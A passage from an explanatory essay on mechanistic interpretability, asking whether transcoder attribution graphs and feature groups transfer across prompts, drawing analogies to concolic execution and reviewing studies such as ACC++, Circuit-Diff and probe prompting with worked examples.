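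Whether collecting graphs helps depends on how many inputs each graph covers. Three runs can cover every path through DART's function h, which accepts about 18 billion billion pairs of integers. Nearly all of those pairs satisfy one path's condition, "x ≠ y and x ≠ 10". By contrast, usually only the original prompt satisfies a graph's exact condition. There are about 10⁴⁷ ways to fill ten positions from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, and though nearly all of them are gibberish, the rest are still far too many to study one by one. Collecting graphs can therefore help only if many prompts have similar graphs.

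### Different circuits for the same task

Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them. They found that each feature was active on only some of the prompts, even for the last step of producing the same word.

The features also became less general as the transcoder grew, which makes transfer harder to improve. A larger transcoder has smaller error terms, so the graph copies less from the run, but its narrower features are more likely to switch on or off when the wording changes.

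Franco and colleagues compared circuits across a much larger set of prompts, using ACC++, which finds the signals behind each attention decision. Their prompts were versions of the sentence in which John gives a bottle to Mary, with the names in different orders and 15 different wordings. They measured the distance between two circuits as the share of their combined connections that appear in only one of them. For example, if two circuits have 150 connections each and share 100, they have 200 distinct connections between them, and 100 of those appear in only one circuit, so the distance is 0.5.

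In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two clear groups, one for each order of the names, and the wording made no clear difference within a group. In Pythia-160M, they formed more groups, each smaller, that followed the wording. So at this level of detail it's too pessimistic to treat every prompt as a path of its own. But belonging to the same group is much weaker than meeting a path condition, because a circuit from ACC++ records which signals drove an attention weight but doesn't require the weight to be the same.

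The two groups in GPT-2 small resemble the two branches of an if-statement. One prompt was "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", which the model completes with "Kelly". Four heads mark "Kelly" with a signal that a language model labeled "second item in a parallel pair". Another head writes the same signal at "to", and this match causes a later head to read from "Kelly" and copy the name.

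This can't work for "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to", because the answer, "Justin", comes first in the pair. The same head copies the name, but in response to more general cues about parallel sentence structure. When Franco and colleagues combined the signals this head received in each group, the two combinations had a negative cosine similarity.

The explanation "this head copies the name that appears once" therefore holds for both prompts, but an explanation that includes why the head reads from that name holds for only one. A single circuit from GPT-2 small doesn't show that the order of the names matters and the wording doesn't, and that claim is false for Pythia-160M.

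Franco and colleagues also traced the task in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese, using the multilingual model mGPT. The circuits grouped first by the order of the names and then by language. The model used many of the same heads in each language, but those heads often responded to signals specific to one language. Circuits for closely related languages were more alike. The distance between circuits correlated at 0.83 with a measure of difference in syntax and at 0.88 with a measure of shared ancestry. But four languages make only six pairs, and Franco and colleagues treat this result as suggestive.

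### Turning on a feature that was off

Concolic execution negates a branch condition and solves for a new input. The equivalent for an attribution graph would be to choose a feature that was off and find a prompt that turns it on. But the graph shows only active features, and no solver returns a sensible prompt.

Researchers write the second prompt themselves. Ameisen and colleagues compared prompts about known people, such as Michael Jordan, with prompts about invented ones, such as "Michael Batkin", and examined the features that were active on at least one prompt in each pair. This is how they found the "can't answer" features, which familiar names suppress in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Researchers can add an inactive feature to a graph if they suspect that it matters, but the method's main attraction is that it doesn't require a hypothesis in advance.

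When DART negates a condition, it keeps all the earlier ones. In a pair of prompts that differ in a name, the features before the name also stay the same, because later words can't affect them. From the name onward, any feature may change. An invented name may also take up more tokens than a famous one, which shifts every later position. Comparing the two prompts therefore shows which features differ but not which difference changed the answer, so researchers need further experiments to find that out.

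Ameisen and colleagues also suggest searching for features that are one ablation away from firing, which doesn't need a second prompt. Suppose a "can't answer" feature has a threshold of 1.5 and a pre-activation of −2, which includes −4 from a feature for Michael Jordan. Ablating the Jordan feature raises the pre-activation to 2, so the "can't answer" feature fires.

The search could easily miss a feature that several others suppress together. If two Jordan features contributed −2 each, removing either would raise the pre-activation only to 0, while removing both would raise it to 2. About 880 features are active on a ten-token prompt to the 18-layer model, so testing them one at a time takes about 880 ablations, but testing every pair takes about 387,000. Even when the search shows that a feature was suppressed, it may not identify a prompt on which that feature would be active.

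*Circuit-Diff* edits a fact in the model's weights and compares the attribution graphs for the same prompt before and after the edit. If the edit moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, features that appear only in the new graph may represent the new fact, and features that disappear may represent the old one.

Simply comparing the two graphs wasn't informative. Over 500 edits, 94.4% of the feature nodes in the edited model's graph counted as newly appeared, although each edit concerned a single fact. The method therefore measures how much features change on neighboring prompts, whose answers the edit shouldn't affect, and keeps only changes above the 99th percentile of that distribution. This reduced the share to 14.0%. For features that weakened or disappeared, the share that passed the same test was 3.2%.

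This affects how we should read a graph's path condition. Two graphs can differ in most of their features while the computation that matters is nearly the same, so counting the features that switch on or off probably exaggerates the difference between two prompts. We need a way to tell which changes are too small to matter, and the neighboring prompts provide one.

The features *Circuit-Diff* selected did affect the model's answers. In 24 edits, activating the top 5% of the appeared features in the unedited model raised the new answer's score by 9.98, compared with 5.90 for the same number of features chosen by their influence in the graph. The two selections suppressed the old answer about equally (−42.4 and −41.3).

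### Function summaries and global weights

Concolic tools avoid repeating work by storing function summaries. Suppose we rewrite the program that crashes on "bad!" so that it calls the same function for each of the four characters:

```
def match(c, target):
    if c == target:
        return 1
    return 0
```

Two runs of `match` are enough to derive its summary:

```
(c = target and result = 1)  or  (c ≠ target and result = 0)
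```

The whole program has 16 paths, but a tool no longer has to run each one. It uses the summary four times, requires the four results to sum to 4, and uses the solver to find an input that works, "bad!". Each half of the summary gives one of the function's results and the condition that produces it.

The nearest counterpart in a transcoder is a global weight, a weight between two features that doesn't depend on the prompt. Ameisen and colleagues define it like a graph's virtual weight, but without the attention heads and the normalization denominator, so it covers only the direct route through the residual stream:

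```
V(s→t) = ( sum over l from l_s to l_t − 1 of dec_s(l) )ᵀ · enc_t
```

In the earlier worked example, V from feature P to feature T is 6 on every prompt. With P active at 3 and a denominator of 10, the edge was 1.8. On a prompt where P is again active at 3 but the denominator is 12, the edge is 1.5. All direct edges into T share the same denominator, so their proportions depend only on the global weights and the activations. This is one reason to expect weights to carry over better than graphs.

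Feature Q reached T through an attention head, so its edge also depended on the attention weight. We could calculate a global weight for every head, but to use these weights we would need to know where each head attends on each prompt, and they would still leave out effects that pass through several heads in sequence.

Even for the direct route, most global weights are misleading. Millions of features share a residual stream, so nearly every pair has some weight between them, including pairs that are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues call this interference. When they listed the largest weights of a "say a game name" feature in the 18-layer model, many of the listed features had no clear connection with games.

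To reduce interference, they multiply each weight by a measure of how often and how strongly the two features are active together in a large sample of text. Here a_s and a_t are the activations of the source and the target, E is the average over the sample, and 1(a_t > 0) is 1 when the target is active and 0 otherwise:

```
ERA(s→t)   = E[ 1(a_t > 0) · a_s ] · V(s→t)
TWERA(s→t) = ( E[ a_t · a_s ] / E[ a_t ] ) · V(s→t)
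```

ERA, the expected residual attribution, is the average direct effect of the source when the target is active. TWERA, the target-weighted version, gives more weight to positions where the target is strongly active, because weak activations often have unrelated meanings. Suppose the sample has four positions and a target T is active at 4, 1, 0 and 0. (Other inputs to T, which the table leaves out, account for the rest of its activation.)

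| Source | Weight to T | Activation at the four positions | ERA | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | 2 | 3, 0, 0, 0 | 1.5 | 4.8 |
| V | 2 | 0, 3, 0, 0 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| B | 0.3 | 20, 20, 20, 20 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| M | −5 | 0, 0, 2, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| N | −5 | 0, 0, 0, 2 | 0 | 0 |

U and V have the same ERA, but U has a higher TWERA because it is active where T is strong. Using TWERA improved the list for the game feature. Another "say a game name" feature and one for ultimate frisbee stayed near the top, and many unrelated features dropped out.

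The table also shows two weaknesses that Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge. First, B has the highest score despite its small weight, because it is always active. Second, M and N both score zero, because TWERA counts only positions where T is active. Suppose T would have been off at the third position anyway, but on at the fourth without N. The weight from M is then harmless interference, while the weight from N is the reason T is off at the fourth position. If N were a feature for familiar names and T a "can't answer" feature, the corrected weights would leave out the mechanism that the Jordan and Batkin prompts revealed.

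TWERA also depends on the sample of text. A feature pair that is rare in the sample gets a low score even if it is important for an unusual prompt. A function summary gives the condition for each result, but an average over typical text can't be used to check whether a particular prompt is typical.

### Addition as a complete case

Arithmetic avoids most of these difficulties because researchers can try every input. Ameisen and colleagues ran Claude 3.5 Haiku on all 10,000 prompts of the form "calc: a+b=" with a and b from 0 to 99. They kept the features that were active on at least 10 prompts and examined the global weights between them, without correcting for interference. Most of the connections made sense. Lookup features like the one in the graph for 36+59 linked features for the two numbers to features for the sum.

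They also plotted each feature's activity on a grid of all 10,000 sums. The grid shows exactly when the feature is on for these prompts, and the weights show what it does when it is on. Together, the grid and weights are close to a function summary, with both the condition and the result.

The graph for 36+59 described one sum, but its "6 plus 9" feature is useful for many others. If the order of the numbers doesn't matter, there are 55 pairs of final digits, so 55 lookup features could handle the ones digit of all 10,000 sums. This fits the idea that parts of a graph carry over to other prompts but whole graphs don't. However, the global weights leave out the attention heads that bring the two numbers to the equals sign. They also describe the transcoder's way of adding, which may differ from the model's.

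Outside arithmetic, researchers usually know when a feature is on only from a sample of texts. Ameisen and colleagues report making many mistakes when they labeled addition features from such samples. For example, they mistook a "6 plus 9" feature for a "sum ends in 5" feature. Both labels fit 36+59, but on 37+58, which also equals 95, the feature should be on only if the mistaken label is right. They used the grid to correct the mistake, but nobody can draw a complete grid for a feature about harmful requests. They also found that the global inputs to general harmful-request features included features for many specific kinds of harm, which is plausible but much harder to check.

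### Do the same features recur?

If parts of an explanation carry over to other prompts, the same features should appear in the graphs of many prompts about the same thing. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, looked for such features in Gemma-2-2B. A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads a concept, such as toxicity, from the model's internal state. They built graphs that explain the scores of probes for toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness, instead of the model's next word.

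For each concept, they counted how often the features that best predicted the probe's score appeared in the graphs of 100 prompts. These features appeared 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature. The graphs differed outside this shared core, though the main text doesn't give a figure for how much. Toxicity and sentiment had the most stable cores. For reasoning, the relevant features were mostly specific to individual prompts.

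A multiple of 21 is easier to reach when the random feature is rare, and here it must have appeared in fewer than 5% of the graphs, because no feature can appear in more than 100%. If it appeared in 2%, the top features would have appeared in 42%, and more than half of the graphs would lack a typical member of the core. The comparison also favors the top features because a feature that hardly ever appears is unlikely to be a good predictor of the score. Palit and colleagues counted only whether a feature was present, so the results don't show whether its activation or its edges were similar across prompts.

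A feature can also recur for reasons unrelated to the concept. The most informative sentiment feature appeared in 87 of 100 cases but fired almost equally on positive and negative texts, so Palit and colleagues suggest that it detects the type of text. In *Circuit-Diff*, a feature that promotes French words was a top feature only in the 4 of 25 edits about French facts, but another feature with no clear meaning was a top feature in 12 unrelated edits. The second feature probably responds to the editing method itself.

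### Testing groups of features on other prompts

Recurring features are more useful if they have the same effect on each prompt. In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) test this with groups of features from the graphs of different prompts. They start with a prompt such as "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". A language model then writes four or five probe prompts, which are similar to the original but vary the important words, and the researchers record where each feature in the graph fires on them.

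Fixed rules then assign each feature a role. A feature may respond to one particular word, to a family of related words, or diffusely to a whole phrase, or it may promote an upcoming word. Features with the same role and name form a group.

Probe prompts can correct a label that a single prompt suggests. On the Dallas prompt, one feature was most active on "is" and could be mistaken for a detector of that word. On the probe prompts, it was also active on "the" and "as", and all three words came just before "capital". The feature therefore promotes saying "capital".

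To test the groups, Birardi and Paulo ran Gemma-2-2B on a prompt about one state, suppressed the groups for that state and amplified the groups from another state's graph. For example, they ran a prompt about Fort Wayne, which the model normally answers with Indianapolis, and amplified the groups for Minnesota. The answer changed to Saint Paul. They did the same for the authors of books, the founders of companies and the first names of painters. The attention patterns were free to change, so the experiment didn't force the expected result as some tests with frozen attention do. The table shows how often the model's answer changed to the intended one:

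| Questions about | Swaps tested | Groups from the graphs | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| State capitals | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Book authors | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Company founders | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| Painters' first names | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% |

Each random set had the same number of features in each layer as the groups it was compared with. Choosing the most influential features in the graphs instead, with the same total influence, worked for only 4.2% of the state swaps and 4.4% of the book swaps, so the grouping mattered. Texas was the only state with a human-labeled graph. For swaps to Texas from the other 49 states, the automatic groups succeeded for 40 states and the human groups for 38.

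This is good evidence that parts of a graph can have their expected effect on a different prompt, at least for simple facts in one model, but it doesn't show that the original mechanism carries over unchanged. For each swap, Birardi and Paulo tried seven combinations of groups, searched for a better strength after a failure, and counted the swap as successful if any combination worked. They searched similarly with random features, so the comparison is fair, but 72.8% is the success rate of the best attempt, not of a prediction made in advance. Some combinations also included the features for the answer itself. Amplifying "say Saint" may produce "Saint" on almost any prompt, which would tell us little about how the model gets from a city to a state and then to a capital.

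*Circuit-Diff* includes a tool that pools results over several phrasings of the same fact. It adds up a feature's scores over all positions in each prompt, which avoids having to match positions between prompts of different lengths. It then divides by that prompt's median score and discards any feature that became stronger on some phrasings and weaker on others. With Φ for the resulting score on each of m prompts, the pooled score is:

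```
pooled = ( (1/m) · sum over prompts of Φ^ρ )^(1/ρ)
```

ρ determines whether the tool favors features that matter a little on every prompt or a lot on a few. A feature with scores of 1, 1, 1 and 1 has a pooled score of 1 for any ρ. A feature with scores of 4, 0, 0 and 0 has a pooled score of 0.25 when ρ is ½ and 2 when ρ is 2. A ρ of ½ is therefore the natural choice for finding features that carry over to other prompts. The paper releases the tool without evaluating it. Adding up scores across positions also loses information that may matter, such as which of two names a feature fired on.

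### Is rough transfer enough?

One could reply that a graph doesn't need to carry over exactly. We understand King's power program best by saying that it multiplies X by itself Y times, which is less precise about any one run than "Z = x·x when y = 2" but covers all of them. Similarly, a researcher who learns that "say during" features lead to "during" doesn't much care which of them fired. If three such features fired on prompts 1 to 5, 4 to 9 and 8 to 12, no single feature would cover more than half of the twelve prompts, but the group would cover them all. The results on state capitals also support this reply, since groups of features taken from one prompt worked on others.

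I think the reply is right about what most explanations are for. But the description of the power program is more than a rough version of one path, because it can be proved from the source code and holds for every positive Y. A group of features has no such proof, and using a group gives up several things that a path condition provides.

The most obvious loss is information about the size of the effects. Different members of a group are active on different prompts, and each has its own weights, so the group's total effect on the next step can change even when its label still fits. Ameisen and colleagues say that, for the same reason, grouping by hand probably loses information and makes it hard to study how mechanisms generalize.

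More seriously, grouping features removes a clear test of whether the explanation applies to another prompt. We can compare two lists of active features directly, but whether two prompts use the same group depends on how the researcher drew it. Ameisen and colleagues chose their groupings to suit the claim they were making about each prompt. If a second prompt activates a new feature with a similar meaning, a researcher can add it to the group, and then no prompt would ever count against the explanation. Fixed rules, like those of Birardi and Paulo, prevent this. However, Birardi and Paulo adjusted their thresholds on pilot examples and didn't measure how much the results depend on those thresholds.

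Grouping can also hide a difference in mechanism. "The model copies the other name" is true of both Kelly and Justin, but GPT-2 small finds the two names in different ways. The description applies to both because it leaves out how the model finds the name. It is enough to predict the answer to another sentence of the same kind, but it is little help with a sentence that names three people, where the result probably depends on how the model chooses.

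Testing whether violating a path condition predicts that an explanation fails would show how much these losses matter. The main texts of Ameisen and colleagues, Franco and colleagues, Palit and colleagues, Birardi and Paulo, and *Circuit-Diff* don't report such a test. In the nearest experiment discussed here, Luger and colleagues replaced Ivory Coast with other African countries, but they followed a single attention weight.

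To test this directly, a researcher could take the graph of one prompt and compare it with other prompts of the same length. For each new prompt, they would count the features that switched on or off and measure how far the attention scores, denominators and error terms moved. Then they would put the new prompt's token vectors into the old graph's equations and compare the predicted answer scores with the real ones. If the path condition is useful, larger violations should go with larger errors, and violations at influential features should affect the error most.

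Birardi and Paulo have released data on 44,596 interventions, including many failures, which could be a starting point for a similar test of grouped features. The researcher would have to add measurements of attention and normalization for each prompt, and rule out other reasons for failure. For example, swaps toward Nevada, Maine and Alaska rarely worked, and Birardi and Paulo attribute this to the low probability the model gives their capitals even on those states' own prompts.
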